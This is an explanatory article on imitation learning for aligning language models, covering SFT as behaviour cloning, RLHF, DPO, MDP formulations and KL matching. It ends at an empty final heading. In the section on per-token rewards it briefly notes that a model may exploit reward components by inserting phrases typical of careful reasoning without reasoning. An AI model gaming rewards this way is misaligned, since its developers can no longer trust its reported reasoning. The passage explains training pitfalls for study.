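# Imitation learning from demonstrations as a method for aligning language models

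## Demonstrations, preferences and the training of language models

Imitation learning trains a machine to act by giving it examples of someone else acting well. A driving system can learn to steer from recordings of human drivers, and a language model can learn to answer questions from answers that people have written. Developers of language models use imitation learning mainly for alignment, which means getting a model to respond as its users and developers intend. It is usually the first training they give a model that can already produce fluent text, and its effect depends on how the model behaves beforehand.

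### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial, give the example of "learning", which may be a single token or may split into "learn" and "-ing". Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program picks one according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. If x is the prompt, y a response of m tokens and π the model, the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

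π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Developers start from random parameters and adjust them, over a vast collection of documents, to raise the probability of each token given the tokens before it. Formally, they minimise the average of −log π(next token | tokens before it). For Llama 3, Zeng and colleagues report more than 15 trillion tokens of training text and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Nobody has to label the documents, because the correct prediction at each position is the token that comes next in the text.

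A pretrained model continues text, which is only sometimes what a user wants. On a web page, the question "What is the color of the sky?" might be followed by an answer or by nine more quiz questions, so a model that predicts web pages well has to give some probability to each. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, attribute the problem to the training objective, since predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. The quality of the training text also varies. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that people of very different skill and purpose wrote it. If half of them hold some misconception, a faithful predictor will repeat it about half the time, whereas a developer would like the model to know about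 the misconception and not assert it.

### Learning from demonstrations

A demonstration pairs a prompt x with a response y that the model should learn to produce. *InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) uses a question about the sky as the prompt and "The color of the sky is blue" as the response. This pair contains several training examples. After the prompt, the correct token is "The"; after the prompt and "The", it is "color"; and so on to the end of the sentence. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each of these tokens by minimising −log π(y | x), averaged over the demonstrations. Pretraining minimises the same kind of loss, but SFT replaces web text with a much smaller set of chosen responses and trains the model to predict each response given its prompt. In imitation learning, this method is called behaviour cloning.

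Imitation learning differs from reinforcement learning in what the learner observes. In reinforcement learning, the learner tries actions, observes a reward (a number measuring how well things went) and changes its behaviour to collect more of it. In imitation learning, the learner has only a record of what a demonstrator, the person or model it copies, did in various situations, and observes no reward.

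Developers accept this restriction for two reasons, both of which apply to language models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) illustrates them with older systems. Sometimes nobody knows how to write down the reward. The builders of ALVINN, a self-driving system of the 1980s, trained it to mimic human drivers because good driving is hard to express as a formula. The helpfulness of a response is no easier to express. In other cases the reward is clear but rare. A program that plays Go at random almost never wins, so the builders of AlphaGo trained it first on expert human games and then with reinforcement learning.

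People can write the demonstrations, as they did for InstructGPT, described below. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of systems that carry out research tasks for a user, describes manual collection as laborious, costly and hard to scale, and sorts the automatic alternatives into two families. In the first, a stronger model writes responses for a weaker one to copy. Sun and van der Schaar, for example, used GPT-4 to write the demonstrations for their 2024 experiments. In the second, the model trains repeatedly on its own output.

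A model can learn from its own outputs if they are filtered first. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes training a model for agents in the physical world this way. The developers first used reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning. The improved version then produced four candidate solutions per query, and the developers kept those that passed a set of checks, including an automatic test of the final answer. They trained the original pretrained model on the roughly one million examples that remained. The pretrained model therefore imitated a later version of itself, and the new information came from the reinforcement learning and the checks.

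### InstructGPT and learning from comparisons

In 2022, OpenAI built the InstructGPT family of models from its language model GPT-3, using a training method that shaped the field. Only the first of the method's three steps is imitation.

In that step, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, selected by a screening test, to write responses to prompts. The prompts came from the contractors themselves and from users of an earlier version of the model. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 of these prompts, paired with the responses, to produce the SFT model. The model's predictions of held-out demonstrations began to worsen after a single pass through the data, but the researchers continued for sixteen passes because people's ratings of its responses kept improving. Accuracy at predicting a demonstrator's exact words is therefore an imperfect guide to how highly people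 rate a model's responses.

The second step collects preference data, which consist of responses to the same prompt and a judgment of which is better. Judging is often easier than writing, so someone who could not write a good poem may still pick the better of two. Contractors ranked four to nine responses from the models for each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

To turn such judgments into scores, the researchers relied on a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has a score r, and that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference:

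P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid function σ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and two points about 88%. A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs the score. Its developers fit it by minimising −log σ(r_A − r_B) over the pairs in which people chose A, which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the contractors' demonstrations scored zero on average.

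Reward models trained on judgments from four fifths of the contractors correctly predicted 69.6% of the judgments made by the remaining fifth. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so the models had little room to improve. The models' individual scores are still noisy.

In the third step the SFT model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores each finished response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the language model to score higher. The whole procedure, from comparisons to optimisation, goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Unrestrained, it would go wrong, because a reward model is reliable only for responses resembling those it trained on, and an optimiser will find the strange ones that it overrates. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from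 the starting model, π_ref:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the model's own responses

The average of the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the new model from the old, and β sets how strongly training penalizes it. A large β keeps the model close to what it learned from demonstrations, and reducing β gives the reward model more influence over its behavior.

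Contractors preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, which has the same 175 billion parameters, 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size GPT-3. GPT-3 did worst. A carefully written prompt with examples improved its results, SFT improved them more, and reinforcement learning produced the best model, which won about 73% of comparisons against the SFT model. This final model started from the SFT model and benefited from further human labour on tens of thousands of additional prompts, so the experiment compares demonstrations alone with demonstrations plus preferences, and does not show which of the two is more effective in equal amounts.

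### Using preferences without reinforcement learning

A reward model can also improve responses without further training. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and a program keeps the one with the highest reward. Each answer therefore takes n times as much computation. Researchers like the method for testing reward models because the language model stays fixed, so any improvement must come from the scoring. Sun and van der Schaar chose it for this reason.

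Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does train the language model but needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It begins from a known solution. For any reward r, the model that best satisfies the penalised objective above is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. In words, the ideal model takes the starting model and multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward. With β = 1, one extra point of reward improves a response's odds against another by a factor of about 2.7; with β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. The trouble is Z(x), a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward instead:

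r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Two responses to the same prompt share it, and it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes their difference. What remains is an expression in the language model's own probabilities, so one can fit the language model to preference data directly, by minimising

−log σ( β log(π(A | x) / π_ref(A | x)) − β log(π(B | x) / π_ref(B | x)) )

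Each DPO training step raises the probability of the preferred response A and lowers that of B, most strongly where the model currently ranks the two in the wrong order. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, DPO did at least as well as PPO on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. The models had up to 6 billion parameters, which is small by present standards.

The quantity β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) is called the implicit reward, and it is also useful outside DPO. For any fine-tuned model and the model it started from, the log ratio between them is a reward for which the fine-tuned model would be the ideal solution. This holds even if the fine-tuning used only demonstrations, so a model trained purely by imitation still defines a score that can be applied to responses no demonstrator wrote.

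### What demonstrations do in current training

In recent reports, developers keep InstructGPT's first step, SFT, but change much of the rest. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), SFT is the first stage after pretraining and covers mathematics, coding, tool use, dialogue, safety and instruction following. The developers found that about one and a half passes through the data worked best, compared with sixteen for InstructGPT. The training data now come largely from other datasets and other models. In *Motif 3* (2026), the developers took most of their demonstrations from the existing Nemotron collections and added synthetic ones. They also trained a preliminary model, looked for the decisions at which it tended to fail, and obtained corrected continuations for similar cases.

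Reinforcement learning follows SFT, now on a far larger scale than in 2022. The company Reflection, in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), describes a four-week run that generated over 100 million attempts at tasks. Where a program can check the result, as with code or mathematics, the reward no longer requires a model of human preferences. Demonstrations bring the language model to a level where it succeeds often enough to learn from rewards, as expert games did for AlphaGo. This is commonly called a "cold start", the term used in the survey *Deep Research*.

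Imitation has also returned at the end of training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a set of specialist models, each with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and then combining them by on-policy distillation. The model being trained writes its own responses, and teacher models supply probabilities for each token. Distillation replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage in DeepSeek's previous recipe. The company also dropped the conventional reward model. For tasks that no program can check, the language model itself judges responses against written criteria, with a small number of human annotations. Reflection's report also describes a stage that merges expert models by on-policy distillation.

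These are developers' accounts of what they did with their own models. They show that SFT on demonstrations is still common practice, but not how much it contributes to a finished model's good conduct.

### Alignment from demonstrations

For most of this history, developers have used demonstrations only for SFT and then moved to another kind of data. In a short note, *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Sun (March 2024) questioned this habit and looked for algorithms that would outperform SFT on the same demonstrations. Later that year, Sun and van der Schaar named the problem "Alignment from Demonstrations" and proposed it as an alternative to RLHF. They argued that demonstrations are cleaner than preference labels, do not require continual querying of annotators, do not rely on assumptions like Bradley–Terry's, and can stay private. They had in mind settings where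 good examples already exist, such as the diagnoses in patients' records or the conversations of experienced customer support staff.

Sun and van der Schaar asked how much a model can learn from a fixed set of demonstrations if it can also generate its own responses, and whether that is more than SFT already extracts. SFT trains the model only on the demonstrator's text, although the model could generate any number of responses to the same prompts without further human labour. By comparing these responses with the demonstrations, a developer might be able to infer a reward that explains the demonstrator's choices. That reward would allow best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning without any preference judgments. But the differences might equally be matters of style that have little to do with quality.

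## Text generation as a sequence of decisions: tokens, states and actions

Each token in a response is a decision because it changes the text from which the model predicts the next token. To apply imitation learning to language models, researchers treat generation as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of a problem in which a learner acts repeatedly and each action affects the situation it faces next. They still have to choose details such as how much text counts as one action, and these choices affect which training methods they can use.

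### The parts of the process

A Markov decision process (MDP) has six parts. Sun defined the central ones for language in the March 2024 note, and Sun and van der Schaar later defined the rest.

| Part | General meaning | For language |
|---|---|---|
| States | The situations the learner can face | The prompt plus the response so far |
| Actions | What the learner can do | Produce any token in the vocabulary |
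| Transitions | The probability of each next state, given a state and an action | Append the token, with certainty |
| Reward | A number for taking an action in a state | A score for the finished response, which demonstrations do not contain |
| Starting distribution | How often each first state occurs | How often each prompt occurs |
| Discount γ | How much a later reward counts, from 0 to 1 | Usually 1 |

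The language model is the policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that affects the future. This is almost automatically true for language, because the state is the whole text so far. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that developers must choose states and actions with this property in mind, since the next token generally depends on all the tokens before it.

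Sun writes the state as a row of C slots, where C is the size of the context window (the most text the model can read at once), and fills empty slots with a placeholder. Just seven slots and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens give about 5.6 × 10³⁵ possible states. Any set of demonstrations covers only a tiny fraction of them, so the model has to generalise to contexts that resemble the ones it has seen.

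The following pairs of states and actions are for Sun and van der Schaar's example prompt, "What is the color of the sky?" Every state includes the prompt.

| Step | Response so far | Demonstrator's action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (empty) | The |
| 1 | The | color |
| 2 | The color | of |
| 3 | The color of | the |
| 4 | The color of the | sky |
| 5 | The color of the sky | is |
| 6 | The color of the sky is | blue |
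| 7 | The color of the sky is blue | end token |

Sun and van der Schaar print this response without an end token, but the last row matters in practice because only that row trains the model to stop. A state that contains the end token is absorbing, meaning no further action changes it. Generation also stops when the response reaches a maximum length. In most reinforcement learning problems the environment determines when an episode ends, but a language model largely determines the length of its own episodes, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of these design choices. Training can therefore change that length without anyone intending it.

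The probability of a trajectory in any MDP is

p(trajectory) = ρ₀(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

where ρ₀ is the starting distribution and T the transition probability. When a transition only appends a token, every T equals 1. What remains is the probability of the prompt times π(y | x), the product of token probabilities from which SFT computes its loss. All the randomness after the prompt comes from the model's own choices.

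The states also form a tree. Each state includes all the tokens so far, so only one sequence of tokens leads to it from a given prompt. In chess, by contrast, several orders of moves can lead to the same position.

### How much text is one action

A developer can also treat the entire response, rather than each token, as one action. The problem is then a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a context (the prompt), picks one option (a response), and receives one reward before the episode ends. The horizon, which is the number of decisions in an episode, falls from perhaps several hundred to 1, but the number of options per decision rises from 128,000 to the number of all possible responses.

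Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, consider generation "essentially a contextual bandit", because the transitions are deterministic and the reward depends on the whole response. *Back to Basics* (2024) uses the same reasoning to argue that modelling partial responses is unnecessary. The argument works because a model receives no new information while writing a single response, unlike a chess player, who has to see how her opponent replies before choosing her next move. Choosing tokens one at a time is therefore equivalent to choosing the whole response from the corresponding distribution.

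The SFT loss is the same whether an action is a single token or the whole response. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so −log π(y | x) equals the sum of the token losses. The DPO loss is also the same in both cases. Its original derivation treated the response as a single action, and in *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) derived the same loss with tokens as actions, because the terms for intermediate states cancel along the response.

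The two views lead to different methods in reinforcement learning, where an algorithm must assign credit to each token. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual practice. PPO takes the token-level view and trains a second network, the critic, to estimate from any partial response how much reward is still to come. Each token gets positive or negative credit depending on whether it raises or lowers that estimate. Bandit-style algorithms compute one number for the whole response and apply it to every token.

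Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, works in this second way. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of four responses are correct, and correct responses earn a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, the correct ones get +1 and the incorrect ones −1. The original version also divides by the length of each response, so an incorrect response of 100 tokens contributes −0.01 per token and one of 1,000 tokens only −0.001. *RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the growth in response length during such training to this even spreading of credit, rather than to the model learning to reflect for longer.

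They also claim more broadly that, under these assumptions, GRPO reduces to repeated SFT in which the model writes responses, a program checks them, and the model trains on the results. On GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and Countdown (combining given numbers to reach a target), this procedure performed about as well as GRPO. If they are right, much of current reinforcement learning is close to imitation of the model's own successes. But their derivation drops the penalty for moving away from the starting model and assumes that updates stay small. The version that matched GRPO also lowered the probability of incorrect responses, which ordinary imitation does not do. Spreading credit evenly across tokens is also a choice of algorithm, since PPO has the same states and the same final reward, but its critic can still credit one token more than another.

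An action can also be a unit between the token and the full response, which people would find more natural. In mathematics, it can be one step of reasoning, such as a deduction in a proof, as *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. Annotators can judge a step because it can be right or wrong in itself, which is rarely true of a token like "the". Yang and colleagues cite PRM800K, a dataset in which people labelled each step of model-written solutions. But somebody must decide where each step begins and ends, since the text does not always mark it.

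For conversations and for agents, which are models that use software tools to complete a task, many developers prefer to use the turn (everything the model writes before someone or something else responds) as the unit. One reason, according to *Stratagem* (2026), which trains models by having them play games against themselves, is that a single reward at the end of a game is hard to divide among thousands of tokens. *Let It Flow* (2025) divides an agent's work into chunks that each end in a tool call or the completion of the task. The vast majority of an agent's tokens have no effect outside the model, so each chunk ends where the outside world can change. With either unit, the model still writes token by token, and the unit determines only how training assigns rewards and makes updates.

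Developers can change which actions are available as well as how large each action is. In constrained decoding, before the model chooses a token, a program removes every token that would break a required format, such as one that would make a command invalid. The model then cannot make that kind of mistake, even in cases its demonstrations did not cover.

### Reward at the end or at every token

Sun gives every action zero reward except the one that finishes the response, which earns r(x, y). This matches how people judge text, since they usually read an answer before deciding whether it helped. It also gives the learner little feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that feedback becomes sparse when a whole response counts as one action with a single reward.

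Suppose the three parts of a response receive rewards of +1, −3 and +2. The return of a part is the sum of the rewards from that part onwards, so the returns are 0, −1 and +2, and the negative return identifies the middle part as the weak one. If the total reward of 0 is given only at the end, every part has a return of 0, and the learner would have to compare many responses that differ in the weak part to find it.

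PPO as used in RLHF mixes the two arrangements. The reward model's score arrives with the last token, but the penalty for moving away from the starting model applies at every token, as −β log(π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)). In the 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues call it a contradiction that developers fit the reward model as if the whole response were one action and then optimise token by token.

A reward can move between tokens without changing which policy is best. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward by

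r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(next state) − Φ(s)

The Φ terms cancel in pairs when the rewards are summed over a response, leaving only Φ(final state) − Φ(prompt). If Φ is zero for finished responses, the total reward of every response to a given prompt changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues use this result, which dates back to 1999 work on robots and games. A useful choice for Φ is the model's expected reward from that state onwards. Each token's new reward then measures how much the token raised or lowered the response's expected reward. This expectation is unknown, though, and the critic has to estimate it, which is difficult.

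Many different per-token rewards can explain the same demonstrator's behavior equally well, which complicates any attempt to infer rewards from demonstrations.

Rewarding every token also carries risks. Yang and colleagues warn that each added component gives the model something new to exploit, and that a model may learn to insert phrases typical of careful reasoning without reasoning carefully. A reward at the end is harder to exploit this way but can reinforce faulty reasoning that reaches a correct answer. Per-token rewards can also bias the length of responses. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) considered rewarding each token with its log-probability under a fine-tuned model. A log-probability is never above zero, so extra tokens can never raise the total, and a model trained on this reward would learn to write short responses. They removed this bias by subtracting the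 token's log-probability under an earlier checkpoint of the same model.

### Discounting and the length of a response

With a discount γ, a reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γᵏ. Problems that go on forever need γ below 1 to keep the sum of rewards finite. A response always ends, so the sum stays finite even with γ = 1, the value that nearly all training frameworks for language models use, according to Yang and colleagues.

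Sun and van der Schaar interpret the discount factor γ as a preference about answer length. With γ = 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as one of 300. With γ = 0.999 and a reward of 1 on the last token, the discounted return at the first token is about 0.74 for an answer of 300 tokens, about 0.05 for 3,000 and practically zero for 300,000. Whether this preference for shorter answers is desirable depends on the task, since a hard mathematical problem may need hundreds of thousands of tokens.

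Discounting also reduces the credit that early tokens receive relative to late ones, although the opening of a response often determines its approach. This may be one reason to control length in other ways. Yang and colleagues describe ThinkPrune, which gives zero reward to any response over a length limit and lowers the limit during training. They regard a discount factor below 1 as a simple alternative that researchers have barely tested.

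### Fixed demonstrations and freshly generated responses

Sun argues that training a language model on a file of demonstrations is not an offline problem, even if the developer has no access to the people who wrote them. In reinforcement learning, "offline" means that the learner cannot try its own actions and see which states follow. A language model always can, because the transition rule is known.

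The table follows the comparison in Sun's note, with the wording simplified.

| Setting | Can the learner generate its own trajectories? | Does it observe rewards? | Does it have recorded behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | No |
| Offline reinforcement learning | No | Only recorded ones | Yes |
| Imitation learning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Offline inverse reinforcement learning | No | No | Yes |

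Alignment from demonstrations belongs in the third row. It is online with respect to the transitions, because the model can generate new responses to the prompts in the dataset, but offline with respect to feedback, because no one rates those responses.

To see the result of an action, the builder of a robot arm has to run a real arm or write a simulator, which may model friction incorrectly. A language model needs neither, and it can start from any point in a text. Given the first half of a demonstration, it can write fifty different endings, then fifty more from three tokens later. Yang and colleagues describe how some researchers rate steps of mathematical reasoning by having the model finish the solution many times from each step and checking the results. They also cite a finding that such ratings are often worse than human ones.

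SFT does not use this freedom. The model's own responses show which states it reaches by itself, and methods that go beyond SFT try to use this information, partly because small departures from the demonstrations might add up over a long response. However, generating text teaches the model nothing about the world, because the outcome of appending a token is certain, whereas a robot that drops a cup learns something about cups. The model's responses contain information about its own tendencies, but information about quality still has to come from the demonstrations or some other judge.

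"Online" has a second meaning in this literature. Zhang and colleagues call learning online when the learner can query the demonstrator about the learner's own outputs. By that definition, Sun's setting is offline. From here on, *online imitation* has this second meaning.

### Users and tools

The argument that transitions are known no longer holds once the model has to wait for outside input. Suppose a user asks whether to take an umbrella. The model writes a search query, a weather service returns "rain from 3 pm", and the model advises taking one. The service's reply becomes part of the state, but the model did not write it and could not predict it with certainty. *SeeUPO* (2026) makes a corresponding distinction when whole responses are the actions, classifying a single-turn task as a contextual bandit and a multi-turn task as a full MDP with real transitions.

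This changes how to train on such a transcript. The log-probability of the trajectory now has two sums after the prompt:

Σ log π(tokens the model wrote | text before them) + Σ log T(tokens from users and tools | text before them)

Only the first sum depends on the model's parameters, so only it belongs in the loss. Developers apply a mask that multiplies the loss on each outside token by zero. *Turn-PPO* (2025) describes this as a straightforward extension of single-turn training. The masked tokens stay in the context, so the model can still use the weather report when giving its advice. Without the mask, SFT would also train the model to write weather reports, and an agent that has learned to produce its tools' replies may invent one instead of waiting for the tool.

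Masking corrects the loss, but the learner still doesn't know the transitions. To try a different query, it has to run the actual search, and some tools, such as those that send emails or delete files, are dangerous to run for practice. Users are even harder to practice with, because the user's second message in a recorded conversation responds to what the demonstrator said and may make no sense after a different reply from the model. A developer can have another model play the user, but the learner then learns to deal with that model's imitation of a user.

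In token-level training, the state grows by one token at a time within a turn but by a whole block of tokens between turns. *Turn-PPO* reports that this mismatch adds noise to the critic's training and makes its estimates less accurate, and proposes treating each turn as a single action instead. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps tokens as actions but assigns each turn's reward to the token that ends the turn.

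The same guide drops the assumption that the text is the complete state. In a text adventure, for example, an agent types "go south" and reads that it is in front of a garden, but it can't see the full map held in the game's program. Such a problem is a partially observable MDP, in which the agent receives observations and has to infer the rest of the state. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes even ordinary RLHF this way, with the tokens so far as the observation. That seems right for many conversations, since the prompt seldom contains everything the user knows and wants. A demonstrator who knows these things can act on information the model lacks, which makes imitation harder in ways that more demonstrations may not fix.

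### Reasoning that the demonstration leaves out

Current reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. In the standard formulation, these tokens are part of the state like any others, and Samineni and colleagues note that the version used for DeepSeek-R1 does not distinguish reasoning from solution. People who write demonstrations also think before they answer, but they rarely write those thoughts down.

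Li and colleagues use a problem about a worker named Eliza, who earns $10 an hour for the first 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for overtime. The task is to find her pay for 45 hours. Someone who solves it finds 400 for the regular hours, then 60 for the overtime, and writes "460". If the demonstration contains only the answer, the model is trained to produce "460" from a state that contains only the question. The demonstrator wrote it from a different state, with 400 and 60 already in mind.

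Let z stand for the missing reasoning. The probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, by whatever route, is

π(y | x) = Σ π(z | x) · π(y | x, z), summed over all possible z

Computing this sum is infeasible because there are too many possible chains of thought. Training on the answer alone avoids the sum by teaching the model to respond without reasoning. That may do little harm for a question about the color of the sky, but it discards the reasoning that a reasoning model relies on for harder questions.

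Another approach is to fill the gap with the model's own reasoning. Samineni and colleagues describe the Self-Taught Reasoner, in which a model writes a rationale and an answer, and trains only on the rationales that led to correct answers. Each rationale is then a plausible route to the demonstrated answer, but not necessarily the one the demonstrator took, and a rationale with two errors that cancel out would still be kept. The method also depends on being able to check the answer, which cannot be done by exact match when the demonstration is a tactful letter. Training on demonstrations from a model that writes out its reasoning avoids the gap, as long as the developer has access to that reasoning.

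Some experimental systems reason without words. Yang and colleagues describe COCONUT, which replaces reasoning tokens with continuous vectors inside the model. These vectors are part of the state, but a written demonstration could not supply them, even if the demonstrator wrote down every thought.

### When the context no longer fits

Long conversations and agents' sessions can exceed the context window. A common remedy is to drop the oldest text, so the transition becomes "append the new token and delete the first one". Two different histories can then end in the same state. Suppose one user mentioned a nut allergy at the beginning and another did not, and the rest of both conversations is identical. After truncation, the model receives the same text in both cases and must give the same probabilities to the same recipes. A demonstrator who read the full conversations would have answered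 the two users differently. The Markov property has failed, and a model trained on both demonstrations can only learn a mixture of the two answers.

Summaries preserve more of the history. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that periodically replaces its history with a summary and continues from the original prompt plus that summary. Another system, PENCIL, erases intermediate reasoning once it is no longer needed. Both deliberately let different histories lead to the same state, which does damage only if the discarded details still matter. When the model writes the summary itself, its choice of what to include determines which parts of the history it can use later. A transcript from a demonstrator who could reread everything contains no examples of that choice, so a developer who wants the model to learn it by imitation has to collect or write summaries as demonstrations too.

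## Supervised fine-tuning as behaviour cloning, and what it matches

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is behaviour cloning applied to text. It trains the model to predict the demonstrator's next token from the prompt and the demonstrator's preceding tokens. Its loss also measures, up to a constant, how far the model's distribution over whole responses is from the demonstrator's, which helps to predict what the model will do when it cannot copy the demonstrator exactly.

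### The SFT loss

Let sₜ be the text before token t, and aₜ the token itself. Since the loss on a response is the sum of its token losses, SFT minimises

L(π) = average of −log π(y | x) = average of Σₜ −log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The right-hand side is the behaviour cloning loss for any policy that outputs probabilities. If the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.8 after "The color of the sky is", that token adds 0.22 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. The loss depends only on the probability of the demonstrated token, so if two models give "blue" the same probability, their loss is the same even if one puts the remaining probability on "azure" and the other puts it on "cheese".

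Training programs often average the loss differently. The experiments in *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning* (2025), for example, average it over the tokens of each response and then over responses, so a token in a 10-token response counts 100 times as much as one in a 1,000-token response. The results below hold exactly for the plain sum.

### Forward KL and reverse KL

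The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

The KL divergence KL(P ‖ Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q generally changes the value, so there are two ways to compare a model π with its demonstrator π_D. Forward KL, KL(π_D ‖ π), averages over the demonstrator's responses, while reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_D), averages over the model's.

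Forward KL splits into two parts:

KL(π_D ‖ π) = average over the demonstrator's responses of [ log π_D(y | x) − log π(y | x) ]
= L(π) − H(π_D)

H(π_D), the demonstrator's entropy, measures how much the demonstrator's responses to the same prompt vary. Training does not change this entropy, so the model with the lowest SFT loss also has the lowest forward KL. Sun concludes from this that SFT matches the distribution of whole responses.

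The entropy term also makes the raw loss a poor measure of imitation quality. If a demonstrator gives each of two answers to a question half the time, even a perfect copy has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69.

Matching whole responses sounds more ambitious than predicting one token at a time. Under forward KL, however, the two are the same, because the divergence between responses is a sum of divergences between next-token predictions:

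KL(π_D ‖ π) = Σₜ average over the demonstrator's states sₜ of KL( π_D(· | sₜ) ‖ π(· | sₜ) )

This sum includes only states that the demonstrator reached. If the model makes a mistake that the demonstrator would never make, its predictions after the mistake do not affect the loss.

In practice, a developer has only samples from the demonstrator's distribution, often just one response per prompt. Sun approximates the distribution by the frequencies in the dataset. With one response per prompt, this approximation implies that the demonstrator always answers a given prompt in the same words, and the model that matches it best is one that has memorised the dataset. SFT is useful because a model trained for a limited time generalises across similar prompts, although the equations do not guarantee this.

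### Matching how often each state is visited

Much of the imitation learning literature compares policies by their occupancy measure, which describes how often a policy visits each pair of state and action:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s)

Occupancy is simple to calculate for text because the states form a tree and a response passes through each state at most once. With γ = 1, the occupancy of a state-action pair is the probability of the prompt multiplied by the probabilities of all response tokens up to and including that action.

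If a developer minimises the forward KL between the demonstrator's occupancy and the model's occupancy ρ, the loss includes −log ρ for each state–action pair in the demonstration. For a three-token response, let ℓ₀, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ be the ordinary SFT losses of the tokens.

| Pair | Tokens that lead to it | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | ℓ₀ |
| Second | 2 | ℓ₀ + ℓ₁ |
| Third | 3 | ℓ₀ + ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ |
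| Total | | 3ℓ₀ + 2ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ |

Dividing by three gives weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3, whereas SFT gives every token a weight of 1. Sun states the general factor for token k as (K − k)/K, which agrees with the table if K is the number of tokens and k starts at 0. But Sun numbers the tokens from 0 to K, which makes K + 1 tokens, so the formula gives the final one, the end token, a weight of zero. A model trained this way would never learn to stop. With Sun's numbering, the factor should be (K + 1 − k)/(K + 1).

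Response length also complicates the derivation. KL divergence assumes that each distribution sums to one, but a policy that writes longer responses visits more pairs, so the occupancies of two policies can have different totals. One remedy is to extend every response to the maximum of T steps by repeating the finished text. The weight of token k, counting from zero, then becomes (T − k)/T. For a three-token response and a maximum of 1,000 steps, the weights are 1, 0.999 and 0.998, which are nearly equal, as in SFT. How strongly occupancy matching favours early tokens therefore depends on how the steps after the end of a response are counted.

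One reason to favour early tokens is that they determine which states the rest of the response will pass through. Sun describes the weights as a way to avoid compounding errors, but they can help only indirectly because the training states still come from the demonstrator. If the model can match the demonstrator perfectly, the weights don't change the ideal result, since the same policy minimises every token's loss at once. They matter when the model has to trade accuracy on one token against accuracy on another. Sun and van der Schaar repeat the derivation and leave experiments on it to future work.

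### Mass-covering and mode-seeking

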